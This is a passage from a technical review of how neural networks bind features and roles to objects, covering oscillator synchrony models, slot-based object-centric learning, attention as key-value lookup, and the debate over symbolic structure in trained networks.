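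Miyato and colleagues tested whether the resulting features separate objects in photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard dataset. The score is the average overlap between each true object and the best-matching region the model found, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Dividing the image into regular blocks | 0.25 |
| Rotating features, without DINO | 0.28 |
| Grouping DINO's features directly | 0.36 |
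| Rotating features, with DINO | 0.41 |
| DINOSAUR, a model with slots, with DINO | 0.44 |
| AKOrN | 0.52 |

AKOrN learned its own features from a large image collection, without needing DINO. The comparison is not entirely even, because Miyato and colleagues obtained sharper regions by processing shifted copies of each image. On CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with complex textures, AKOrN scored 88.5 out of 100 for grouping, while the best slot model they compared it with scored 92.9.

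AKOrN also solved every Sudoku in a test set similar to its training puzzles. On harder puzzles with fewer given digits, it solved 17% with the number of steps used in training and 52% with more steps. A similar attention network without oscillators improved from 14% to 34%. AKOrN's best result, 89.5%, came from making 4,096 attempts at each puzzle and keeping the one with the lowest "energy", a measure of how well the oscillators fit their connections and inputs. The comparison between 52% and 34% is better evidence that the oscillators themselves help. But Sudoku tests constraint solving more than binding, because each cell already has its own token.

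Later results are mixed. Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, added Kuramoto phases to an image classifier, which then recognized overlapping handwritten digits better than the same kind of network without phases. When an image contained two 9s, each got a different phase, so phases can distinguish individuals of the same kind, as Marcus's example of two identical cups requires. But the training method rewarded matching phases within a digit and different phases between digits, so it needed information about which pixels belonged to which digit. *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) reports nearly perfect synchrony within objects in a spiking network, but the objects were two squares of different brightness, which a brightness threshold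 could also separate.

Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, found the original AKOrN difficult to train on a harder Sudoku collection and had to modify it. In a puzzle that the modified network solved, the vectors for cells with the same digit ended up pointing in similar directions. The researchers then pushed apart the vectors for cells where the network predicted different digits. This clearly improved results in four of six combinations of model and task. At least two of those four involved models without oscillators, so the benefit of separating vectors is not specific to synchrony.

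### Language models and scale

There is less evidence for language. In *Kuramoto Attention*, Nunley (2026) built small language models in which each token consists of phases, and attention pulls these phases towards those of the tokens it selects. With 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), the models predicted computer code slightly better than ordinary transformers of the same size and did about equally well on Wikipedia text. With 1 million parameters, they did slightly worse on both. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) proposes replacing attention altogether with a formula for synchronization.

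Results from models with 5 million parameters do not establish that synchrony would still help at the size of current language models, which have billions. Miyato and colleagues expect AKOrN to do poorly on memory tasks. Its vectors always have length 1, so a single oscillator, unlike a rotating feature, cannot represent whether a feature is present.

Nunley's results also don't show that synchrony binds words to roles. In a trained model, each token's phases were close to those of the tokens it attended to, while phases across all tokens were more spread out. This pattern is compatible with binding, but attention could also produce it by grouping words that are merely nearby or similar. A stronger test would give a large model "Mary loves John", shift the phases of "Mary" to match those of the beloved, and check whether the model then answers that Mary is the one who is loved.

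## Separate slots for separate objects

Tensor products and phases keep several objects apart while using the same units for all of them. A simpler way is to give each object its own units. A slot is a part of a network's state reserved for one entity, with the same format as the other slots. If one slot holds (1,0,1,0) for a red square and another holds (0,1,0,1) for a blue circle, the two vectors are not added together, so the superposition catastrophe does not arise. The difficulty is getting a network to fill its slots correctly from an image whose objects are not marked.

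### Fixed routes

Greff and colleagues argue that networks need slots or something equivalent because the routes that information takes through a regular network hardly change after training. People understand new situations by breaking them into familiar pieces and recombining these. To do the same, a network must combine information from many units in whatever way the situation requires. A regular network can therefore do well on the combinations it has routes for and still fail on others.

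They doubted that more data or larger networks would solve this, and for the reasons given earlier they did not want to attach a symbolic program. Instead, they proposed a small set of inductive biases, which are preferences built into a network's design before training. The network should learn the rest, including what objects there are.

"On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks" (2020) cites some failures of models that researchers have since replaced. Image classifiers relied on texture more than on shape, so scrambling a picture while preserving its local details affected them less than it affected people. Agents that had learned the video game Breakout failed when the paddle was in a slightly different place or the screen had an extra wall. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and the agents had learned from one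 game. Recent work on slots starts from vision transformers such as DINOv2, already trained on large image collections. The older results show that a network can score well without representing objects, but they don't show that these newer models also fail to represent them.

Greff and colleagues accepted large language models as evidence that scaling might be enough for text, but they remained "pessimistic" about raw perceptual data such as images.

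### Geckos, fruit and scales

They illustrate each of their three subproblems with a picture. The one for segregation is a photograph of two leaf-tailed geckos on a branch. The geckos have nearly the same texture as the bark, and only disconnected pieces of the larger gecko and the branch are visible. A viewer still sees two animals and a branch. Recognizing "gecko" is not enough to separate the two animals, because both are geckos.

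For representation, they use a red apple and a green pear, whose features add up to the same pattern as those of a green apple and a red pear. For composition, they use a pair of scales. One picture shows that a circle is heavier than a square, and another shows that a star is heavier than the circle. A viewer can work out that the star is heavier than the square, although no picture shows the two together. To make the same inference, a network must apply "heavier than" to any pair of objects and then combine the two results.

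Greff and colleagues conclude that the representations of objects must stay separate and share a format. Separation should not depend on what the objects are like, or the network could not separate two similar objects or handle a new combination. The features of one object should also appear and disappear together, so that when the apple leaves the scene, its colour goes too. A shared format lets the network compare any two slots in the same way. If the fifth number in one slot measured redness and the fifth number in another measured size, the network would need a different way of comparing colours for every pair of slots. A shared format also lets the network apply what it learns about grasping one object to others.

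A few slots may be enough, since estimates of human working memory range from three to nine objects. But each slot has to keep representing the same object over time, and appearance alone cannot ensure this. Different objects can look identical, like the three cups in a game of cups and balls, where the player must track one of them. An object can also change its appearance and remain the same individual, as when a fairy-tale prince turns into a frog.

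What counts as an object depends on the task. Someone carrying a stack of chairs does best to treat it as one object, while someone counting the chairs needs to treat them separately. Greff and colleagues therefore thought that people could never label enough examples, and that networks would have to discover objects mostly without labels. They suggested using predictability as a guide, so that an object is roughly a region whose parts predict one another much better than they predict their surroundings. For example, the visible half of a balloon is a good basis for guessing the half hidden behind a branch, but the surrounding forest gives no sign of a balloon that is completely hidden.

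### Four kinds of slot

When slots share a format, the network needs a way to assign each object to a slot. Greff and colleagues distinguish four designs by how they make this assignment.

| Kind of slot | What decides an object's slot | What the slots cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | nothing fixed; any slot can take any object | more objects than there are slots |
| Sequential | the step at which the network attends to the object | several objects at the same moment, without a further mechanism to collect them |
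| Spatial | the object's location | one lasting identity for an object that moves, or several objects crowded into one location |
| Category | the object's type | two objects of the same type |

Convolutional networks have spatial slots. They compute a vector for every location with the same weights, so a ball that rolls across the picture passes from one vector to the next. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and others developed, have category slots, in which each group of units specializes in one type of thing, so they cannot represent Marcus's two identical cups. A network with sequential slots can represent both cups and can take more steps when a scene is crowded, but what it stores at one step may influence the next, so the slots are not always independent.

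Instance slots are the most general kind, and can hold two cups as easily as a cup and a plate. They also make it hardest to allocate objects to slots, because the slots are all alike. A network that fills each slot independently will put the same object in all of them.

Greff and colleagues count transformers among the networks with instance slots, because each token has its own vector and all the vectors share the same format. In a vision transformer, though, each token starts as one patch of the image, so a large object is at first split across many tokens.

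### How Slot Attention fills its slots

The most widely used solution to the allocation problem comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. Their method works as follows:

1. An image network turns the picture into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each location, and each vector includes information about its position.
2. The method draws $K$ starting slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$ at random from a single bell-shaped distribution, whose centre and spread it has learned.
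3. Each location gets a key $k(x_i)$ and a value $v(x_i)$, and each slot gets a query $q(s_j)$. The score $M_{ij} = k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the length of these vectors, measures how well location $i$ matches slot $j$.
4. A softmax turns the scores into weights, so that the weights of each location add up to 1 across the slots:
$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(M_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(M_{il})}.$$
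5. Each slot receives the weighted average of the values, $u_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\,v(x_i) \big/ \sum_i a_{ij}$.
6. A small recurrent network, with the same weights for every slot, combines $u_j$ with the slot's old content. The method then returns to step 3. In training it makes three rounds.

The fourth step is unusual because it makes the attention weights add up to 1 across the queries, so if one slot gains a larger share of a location, the other slots must lose some of theirs. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 across the items that a query reads from, so each query's weights don't depend on the other queries.

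Suppose a picture has only two locations, one with a square and one with a circle, and there are two slots, A and B. On the square, A scores 4 and B scores 2. On the circle, both score 1. The two ways of normalizing give the slots very different contents:

| | Square's share of A | Circle's share of A | Square's share of B | Circle's share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 95% | 5% | 73% | 27% |
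| Slot Attention | 64% | 36% | 19% | 81% |

With ordinary attention, both slots fill mainly with the square and contain little of the circle. With Slot Attention, slot A gets 88% of the square's weight and slot B gets 12%, while the two slots share the circle equally. B's input is therefore mostly circle. After the update, B's query can match the circle better, and the next round can separate the slots further.

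The random start matters because the slots share all their weights. If two slots started out identical, they would receive identical updates and stay identical. Because every slot's starting values come from the same distribution, no slot has a permanent speciality, and researchers can add more slots after training.

Nothing described so far makes the network separate objects. In the main experiments, a decoder turned each slot separately into a picture and a mask marking the region that the slot accounts for. The masks determined how to blend the pictures into one image, and training reduced the difference between this image and the original. Each slot can hold only limited information, so describing a region whose parts predict one another is efficient, as Greff and colleagues' balloon example suggests.

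### Early results on synthetic scenes

In 2020 the method worked very well on simple computer-generated images. The scores below measure how well the masks matched the true objects, excluding the background. A score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. For comparison, Locatello and colleagues replaced Slot Attention with ordinary layers that produced the same number of vectors in a fixed order.

| Images | Slot Attention | Ordinary layers |
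|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, up to six solids | 98.8 | 60.4 |
| Multi-dSprites, up to five flat shapes | 91.3 | 60.3 |
| Tetrominoes, three block figures | 99.5 | 25.1 |

The Tetrominoes figure leaves out one of five training runs, in which the network cut the images into stripes. The method did not depend on colour, since it scored 98.5 on a greyscale version of CLEVR. Segmentation also stayed strong when a network trained on scenes of up to six objects received eleven slots and scenes of up to ten objects, whereas a conjunctive code would have no obvious way to handle the extra objects.

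Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complicated textures and backgrounds. If a decoder has to reproduce every pixel of a lawn, giving a dog on that lawn its own slot does little to reduce the error. Slots may then represent blocks or bands of the image instead of objects, a failure that *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) calls slot collapse and describes as the main way such models fail.

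### Photographs

Changing what slots reconstruct made them usable on photographs. DINOSAUR, which Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, reconstructs the features that a pretrained DINO model computes for the image, rather than the pixels themselves. These features already capture much of what is in each patch. *QASA* (2026) lists feature reconstruction among several directions of work since 2020, along with stronger decoders such as diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

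*Slot-RAE* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) combines the two ideas by training a diffusion decoder on DINO's features. It can generate a coherent new scene from slots taken from separate photographs. This is fairly direct evidence that a slot's content works outside its original context, as Greff and colleagues required. For video, the model SAVi adds motion cues so that slots persist from frame to frame. Researchers have also begun to use slots in systems that plan ahead, such as the one in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

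Finding the objects in photographs remains hard. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained DINOSAUR with seven slots on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. DINOSAUR scored 39.9, whereas Slot Attention had scored 98.8 on CLEVR by the same kind of measure. With 35 slots, DINOSAUR's score fell to 20.3, presumably because the extra slots split objects into pieces.

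Part of the problem is that a photograph has no single correct division. A chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, and training a model to reconstruct the image does not specifically lead it to the division a person had in mind. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tried to represent both levels by finding objects first and then the parts within each object. The parts helped somewhat in answering questions, but they matched only 2.2% of the parts that people had outlined.

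### The challenge from segmentation models

A general segmentation model outlines objects in an image without needing to identify them. Unlike Slot Attention, it learns from large numbers of outlined examples. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared two such models, SAM and HQES, with slot models on computer-generated scenes of scanned household objects. Neither SAM nor HQES had been trained on these scenes. The scores are the average overlap with the true objects, out of 100.

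| Model | MOVi-C (3 to 10 objects) | MOVi-E (11 to 23 objects) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 73.5 | 69.7 |

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely solved and that slot methods are no longer the way to do it. SAM trained on 11 million images, but HQES needed only about 151,000. This is strong evidence, for pictures of physical objects, against Greff and colleagues' claim that labelled examples could not cover the variety of objects.

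This is weaker evidence against slots themselves. Rubinstein and colleagues use masks to cut out each object and pass it separately through an image network, which produces one vector per object in a common format. In Greff and colleagues' terms, these vectors are instance slots filled by a different method. Masks alone also do not show which objects matter. When the task was to classify the main object despite a misleading background, good masks helped a lot, but choosing the right one remained difficult. One of the two selection methods used the correct answer to pick the mask, so its results show what is possible with the masks rather than how well a working system would perform.

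Defenders of learned slots can add that outlines exist for images but not for most of the other things Greff and colleagues wanted to cover, such as voices in a crowd or abstract concepts. That is a fair point about the aim, but nearly all the evidence for slots also comes from images.

### Do slots help with new combinations?

The more important reply is that slots were meant to help networks generalize, not just to outline objects. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, using three synthetic worlds. One of these, in the style of the dataset CLEVRTex, has 192 possible objects, each a combination of shape, size and material. They kept 20% of the combinations for the final test and trained on some of the rest. The medium version allowed about half as many objects in training as the easy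 version, and the hard version about half as many as the medium. The test objects therefore combined familiar shapes, sizes and materials in ways the networks had not seen in training.

A transformer then answered questions about the images using either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or seven slots that a version of DINOSAUR had computed from those vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about new combinations.

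| Training set | Small transformer, patches | Small transformer, slots | Larger transformer, patches | Larger transformer, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| Hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots were clearly better with the small transformer. Compressing the patches to seven vectors in two other ways lowered the scores, so the gain did not come just from having fewer vectors. Kapl and colleagues also found that slots needed fewer training images. They conclude that slots generalize better whenever data, diversity or computing power is limited.

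Their figures support a narrower claim. With the larger transformer, the advantage of slots on the hard version almost disappeared. In the other two worlds, slots gained at most 1.6 points with the small transformer and 0.4 with the larger one, and sometimes did worse. Slots seem to help a network group patches, but a network with enough layers and examples can do much of the grouping without them.

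### Slots and patches on real photographs

On photographs, patch vectors usually outperform slots. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, connected slot models to language models and asked questions about images. The best slot model, using seven slots, scored 82.7% at saying whether an object was present, close to the 83.3% scored with 196 patch vectors. The gap was larger on SugarCrepe, where the best slot model scored 83.2% and patches scored 88.1%. Separate slots ought to have helped on this test, because the system must choose between a correct caption and a slightly wrong one, for instance with two attributes swapped.

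*Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with more language models. Patches outperformed slots in nearly every comparison, and the gap was largest when the system had to locate an object from a description. With one language model, DINOv2's patches scored 67.4% on this task and the best slot model scored 45.1%. Increasing the number of slots from 7 to 144 barely improved the answers on other tests, so a shortage of slots does not explain the gap.

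Dey and colleagues then asked whether the masks or the contents of the slots caused the problem. They kept the masks from FT-DINOSAUR, a slot model that produces good ones, but replaced each slot with the average of DINOv2's vectors inside its mask. A simple classifier could then identify the category of 61% of objects from their vectors, up from 49%, and the system also answered questions better. They infer that filling the slots destroys information.

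That conclusion may be too general. When they did the same with DINOSAUR, the slots and the averages performed almost equally well, at 62.8% each for category. Unlike DINOSAUR, FT-DINOSAUR retrains the DINOv2 network on COCO, a comparatively small dataset. Singh and colleagues suggest that such retraining can make features less general, which would explain the loss without Slot Attention being the cause. But the averages also contain less information than the full set of patches, so describing an object with one vector loses some detail however the network computes that vector.

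The same experiment partly supports slots. When both models used averaged DINOv2 features, the one with the better masks gave better answers. Accurate grouping is therefore useful, but current slot models lose too much detail to benefit from it. How well a slot model finds objects is also a poor predictor of how useful it is. FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks of four models that Singh and colleagues compared, but the lowest accuracy on general questions.

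These results count against the 2020 prediction. Slot models now depend on features from pretrained vision transformers, which have no slots for objects, and language models usually perform better with those features alone. Dey and colleagues report that the patch features already contain information about which patches belong to the same object.

### Relating the slots

Even perfect slots would not solve the problem of composition, because a network would still have to learn to use their separate, uniform contents in a general way. Kapl and colleagues included a system that received the true properties of every object, so it didn't have to find or encode them. It answered nearly perfectly about familiar combinations, but its accuracy on new ones dropped notably when it had trained on fewer kinds of object.

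For this part, Greff and colleagues considered graph neural networks promising. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. Here, each node holds the vector $h_i$ of one object, and each edge stands for a relation. In a typical version, the network updates every object with

$$h_i' = g\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j} f(h_j, h_i)\Big),$$

where the sum covers the objects with an edge to object $i$. The function $f$ computes a message from one object to another, and $g$ combines the messages with what the object's vector already contains. Both are small networks, and they have the same weights for every pair. If $f$ learns to compare the weights of a circle and a square, it can apply the same comparison to a star and a circle, provided that their vectors share a format. The order of the inputs also matters, so a message from John to Mary can differ from one from Mary to John. Repeating the update lets information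 travel along a chain, as the problem with the scales requires.

Greff and colleagues cite work in which such networks generalized more systematically than standard ones, for example in predicting how physical objects move. But these networks have to be given edges. Designers have connected objects that are close together, or used a parser to find the structure of a sentence. Connecting every object to every other avoids the choice, but it requires $n(n-1)$ messages for $n$ objects, and the network loses the guidance that the right structure would provide.

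Attention offers a compromise in which the network computes all the messages but weights them according to the current input, in effect choosing its edges anew each time. Greff and colleagues point out that a transformer is a kind of graph network in this sense, with tokens as its nodes. The transformer has separate vectors in a common format and flexible connections between them, but no component that assigns one vector to each object.

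## The case that ordinary networks learn to bind

A transformer has a vector for each token and an operation, attention, that moves information between tokens. Some researchers argue that this is enough for it to learn to bind when trained on large amounts of data, even though nobody designed it to represent objects or roles. To continue "Mary lent John her car, so the car belongs to", a language model has to represent who owns what, and training adjusts the weights to make the right name more likely. If binding improves enough predictions of this kind, a network should learn to bind without slots, a symbolic program, or a built-in way of multiplying roles and fillers.

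### Attention as a lookup

*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares keys to a book's index entries and values to its pages. An index entry helps a reader find a page but doesn't contain the page's content. A token's key determines which queries match it, and its value determines what those queries retrieve. Separate matrices produce keys and values, so training can make keys easier to tell apart without changing the values.

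Suppose a model has read "the square is red and the circle is blue". An earlier layer has copied "square" into the vector for "red" and "circle" into the vector for "blue". The first token can then have a key for "square" and the value red, (1,0), while the second has a key for "circle" and the value blue, (0,1). A later token needs the colour of the square. If its query matches the two keys with scaled scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the weight on red is

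$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}.$$

| Scores for "square" and "circle" | Weight on red | Weight on blue | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 98% | 2% | (0.98, 0.02) |
| 4 and 3 | 73% | 27% | (0.73, 0.27) |

In the first case, the output is almost pure red. If the text had described a blue square and a red circle, the same trained matrices would have returned (0.02, 0.98). *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) contrasts attention with regular networks, in which each neuron always has the same inputs, and concludes that "attention implements variable binding". It compares each attention head (one of several attention operations running in parallel) to an argument of a function. For loves(x, y), one head could look up the lover and another the beloved, and the same computation would apply to whatever they returned.

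In the second case, the keys are too similar, and more than a quarter of the output is the wrong colour. Tensor products suffer the same interference when roles overlap. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Attention as Binding*, makes the comparison explicit by treating queries and keys as roles, values as fillers, and attention as approximate retrieval of a filler. The approximation is best when keys are nearly orthogonal and attention falls on only a few tokens. Softmax helps by exaggerating differences between scores. A memory that only added up outer products of keys and values would mix the colours in proportion to the scores, so scores of 4 and 3 would give 57% red and 43% blue.

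### More candidates

Interference also grows with the number of items. If the right key leads each of the other $n-1$ keys by $\Delta$, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n-1}.$$

If one item's score is 4 higher than each of the others, softmax gives it 98% of the weight with two items, 86% with ten, 36% with a hundred and 5% with a thousand. To keep 98% with a thousand items, the lead would have to be about 11. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every item's weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of items.

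A network can learn the right comparison and still fail for this reason. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained a network to pick the highest-priority item from sets of up to 16. On sets of 4,096 items, it was right only 42% of the time. With the same weights, it was right on at least 99.96% of sets when an all-or-nothing count of competing items replaced the soft count used in training. But Gershman and colleagues point out that when a memory makes a hard choice, returning only the best match, a little noise can make it return something completely different.

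Some questions are hard for attention even with few items. A network can answer "Which town is nearest the start?" by scoring each town separately. But "Can we get from the start to the goal by two roads?" depends on whether some middle town has a road to each, so it involves two pairs of towns at once. Ordinary attention can answer this only if each town's vector already contains the relevant facts. Mohsenvand instead proposes a layer that keeps a state for every pair of items. Used alongside a language model with 7 billion parameters, the layer correctly answered every question about who was whose ancestor in lists of 1,000 family statements. The accuracy of the language model alone fell to 44%.

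That result favours a special module, but another of Mohsenvand's comparisons favours scale. On CLUTRR, a test with short stories about families, the layer raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 33.3% to 64.6%. The best frontier reasoning model scored 73.2% without the layer, so a larger, better-trained model can make up for not having it, at least when the stories are short.

### What separate tokens solve

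A transformer keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token, so the vectors for "Mary" and "John" don't have to share one set of units. This removes part of the superposition catastrophe. Two mentions of "cup" also get two vectors, so the network can represent Marcus's two identical cups if the text mentions each one separately.

Keeping separate vectors makes memory grow with the length of the text, as *Key-Value Means* (2026) notes. Some newer models, such as Mamba, instead compress the text into a state of fixed size. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) cites evidence that such models are often worse at recalling associations, and that repeating the prompt helps because the model has then processed the question before it processes the text again. We would expect this if separate vectors make binding easier.

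Information about several entities must still meet in one vector sometimes, for example at the token from which the model predicts the next word. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with the expression (a/b)/(c/d). Suppose that in one layer each numerator takes in its denominator through a matrix $V$, giving $a + Vb$ and $c + Vd$. In the next layer, the main division sign attends equally to both fractions through a matrix $U$. Apart from a constant factor, it receives

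$$U(a+Vb) + U(c+Vd) = U\big(a+c+V(b+d)\big).$$

Exchanging $b$ and $d$ changes nothing, so (a/d)/(c/b) produces the same vector. The ambiguity disappears if two heads read the two fractions through different matrices:

$$U_1(a+Vb) + U_2(c+Vd) = U_1a + U_1Vb + U_2c + U_2Vd.$$

Here $U_1V$ marks the denominator of the first fraction and $U_2V$ that of the second. The matrices serve as roles without an added binding operation. The 2019 paper described it as unclear how a standard transformer would learn such a clean separation, and proposed multiplying by explicit role vectors instead.

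Later experiments show that networks can encode structure in one vector without this help. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a transformer whose output stage could use only one vector. It learned to copy, reverse and interleave lists of up to six letters almost perfectly, as did a network with no attention. Tensor products of letters and positions closely approximated the vectors of both networks.

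McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the networks might be using an unrelated vector for every pairing of letter and position. They fitted the approximation without some pairings, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If the vectors were unrelated, the approximation could only have guessed how to place the remaining letters, and with three letters left it would have been right one time in six. It did much better than that for nearly all the networks, so a letter's contribution in one position was systematically related to its contribution in another.

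### Learning to follow variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched a transformer learn variable binding from scratch. It read 17-line programs with lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and had to give the value of one variable. Finding the answer took up to four steps, and other lines contained irrelevant assignments. Learning had three phases:

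1. At first the network only learned to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the network was mostly giving the number from the first or second line. This often worked, since long chains tended to start there.
3. Finally it learned to follow the chains, and reached over 99.9% on new programs.

The researchers confirmed the last step by replacing internal vectors with ones computed on a program with a different starting number and observing where this changed the answer. The old shortcut for the first line remained active, and the general mechanism overrode it when necessary. Training did produce binding, but only after a shortcut had stopped improving performance. If the shortcut had always worked on the training data, training would not have favored the general mechanism.

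In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found a mechanism much like the lookup with red and blue. Their two-layer transformer read assignments such as "b = 17" and then a sum such as "b + 19", with addition modulo 59. In the first layer, each number received information about the variable just before it. In the second, the final token attended to the numbers whose variables appeared in the sum. The same circuit then added the numbers, whether they came from variables or appeared directly in the sum.

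The network got 99.6% of sums right when the first variable had never been in that position during training. It also got 99.4% right for pairs of numbers it had never added in any form. It had to be trained on at least about a quarter of all possible pairs to generalize this way. Both experiments tested new combinations of familiar items, and neither tested the harder case that Marcus raised, in which a variable name is absent from training.

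### Three properties of symbol systems

Griffiths and colleagues argue more broadly that modern networks have three properties that classicists have used as evidence for symbols in the mind, and have them to a comparable degree.

**Compositionality.** Large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Griffiths and colleagues don't credit the transformer alone for this, because networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data often still fail to generalize systematically. Scale helps, and so does meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to get better at learning new ones. They concede that changing the capitalization or misspelling a word can still alter a language model's behaviour unexpectedly.

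Griffiths and colleagues report, as evidence of productivity, that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Most of its new sentences were grammatical, though not always true. Networks often fail on sequences much longer than those in training. But people also lose track of deeply nested sentences, and Griffiths and colleagues think memory limits may explain some failures in both. The formal proofs that models have written since then strengthen the case for productivity.

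Any set of examples fits many rules, so a learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others. Told that "1,2 → 3" is valid, one learner might think of counting and guess "3,4 → 5", while another might prefer familiar characters and guess "3,4 → 3". Symbolic models had suitable preferences built in, and used them to explain how people learn from few examples. Griffiths and colleagues reply that a network can learn these preferences. For example, after meta-learning, a network can learn a formal language from a few examples.

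The last argument is the weakest as an account of people. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, and networks trained on human amounts of text have much less impressive abilities. But the main claim of Griffiths and colleagues doesn't require networks to learn as people do. They argue that if networks without built-in symbols produce the same behaviour as people, that behaviour is no longer good evidence that people have such symbols, even if it turns out that they do.

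### Describing the problem and the solution

Griffiths and colleagues still use symbols at Marr's computational level, to describe the problem that networks approximately solve. In Marr's own example, aerodynamics explains what a bird's wings have to achieve, and its feathers, muscles and bones explain how they achieve it. Similarly, logic can define which conclusions follow from "A and B" even if nobody's head contains a rule that deletes "and B".

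LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, show how useful symbolic descriptions can be even when researchers make no claim about the underlying mechanism. They studied wrong answers to ARC, a set of puzzles in which one infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a correct program, and the researchers kept any changed program that produced exactly that answer. They found such programs for 49% of people's errors and about half of reasoning models' errors. These programs differed from a correct one by about three line edits on average.

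LeGris and colleagues say that their method does not by itself describe how anyone arrived at a rule. Typically two different programs fitted the same error, so it was impossible to tell from the answer alone which one a person had used, if any. Still, the result complicates Griffiths and colleagues' expectation that networks will explain people's departures from the symbolic ideal, because many of those departures also have short symbolic descriptions.

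### Learning from symbol users

One objection is that language models learn from text, code and mathematics written by people who already use symbols. The structure may come from the data, in which case the networks have copied an ability and their success doesn't explain how it arises.

Griffiths and colleagues accept that modern networks resemble human cognition only when trained on data that symbolic systems generated, and take this as a reason to keep symbols at the computational level. They add that children encounter symbolic systems too, especially at school, although reading vast amounts of code is not a realistic substitute for a child's experience. Networks trained on what a child sees and hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

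The objection does little to weaken the claim that networks can learn to bind, since a network that binds correctly does so regardless of where its training data came from. It is a much more serious problem for the claim that people learn to bind the same way, because the first people to use language had no earlier symbol users to learn from. Exposure to symbols therefore cannot fully explain the human ability.

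### What counts as implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that a network that learns to bind has simply implemented a symbol system. Woydt and colleagues point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the internal states of such a network would be "irrelevant for psychological theory".

A classicist can also question whether the transformer is an ordinary network. Conventional computers bind variables by storing values at addresses, and Griffiths and colleagues themselves describe attention as a form of memory addressing. Transformers also apply the same matrices at every position, and Marcus said a designer could use similar weight sharing to make a network learn the identity function. This is a good objection to the claim that learning does everything. McCoy and colleagues trained networks without attention that are evidence against the objection, but those networks handled only six letters.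 "Without a special module" therefore has to mean without a part reserved for objects or roles. The designers still supplied a general way to look things up, and training determined what to store and when to retrieve it.

Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks implement symbol systems. They think the truth probably lies between networks that implement symbol systems exactly and networks that make symbols unnecessary, and they call for a better theory of when one system implements another. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) identifies one source of confusion: "implementing" can mean running an algorithm on a computational architecture, or building that architecture out of physical parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that one architecture, a network, can implement another, a classical one. Researchers can find out whether a brain does this only by examining it,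 and the same should be true of a trained transformer.

McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism, their co-author Smolensky's name for the view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realize them only approximately. When they edited role-filler pairs inside GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, its answers changed as predicted 90.3% of the time on average. They argue that a true symbol system would have responded correctly every time. But some of the failures may come from the researchers' approximation of the vectors and not from the model.

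Their other evidence is harder to explain that way. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector GPT-OSS computes for the final full stop. It got 71% of sentences exactly right from the real vectors, but 96% from idealized tensor-product versions, which it had never trained on. So the real vectors seem to contain a symbolic structure with something else mixed in. If the remainder is only noise, Fodor and Pylyshyn can dismiss it as a detail of the hardware. McCoy and colleagues suspect, but have not yet tested, that it helps the network combine strict rules with the looser, statistical side of language. If so, a purely symbolic description would leave out part of how the network works.

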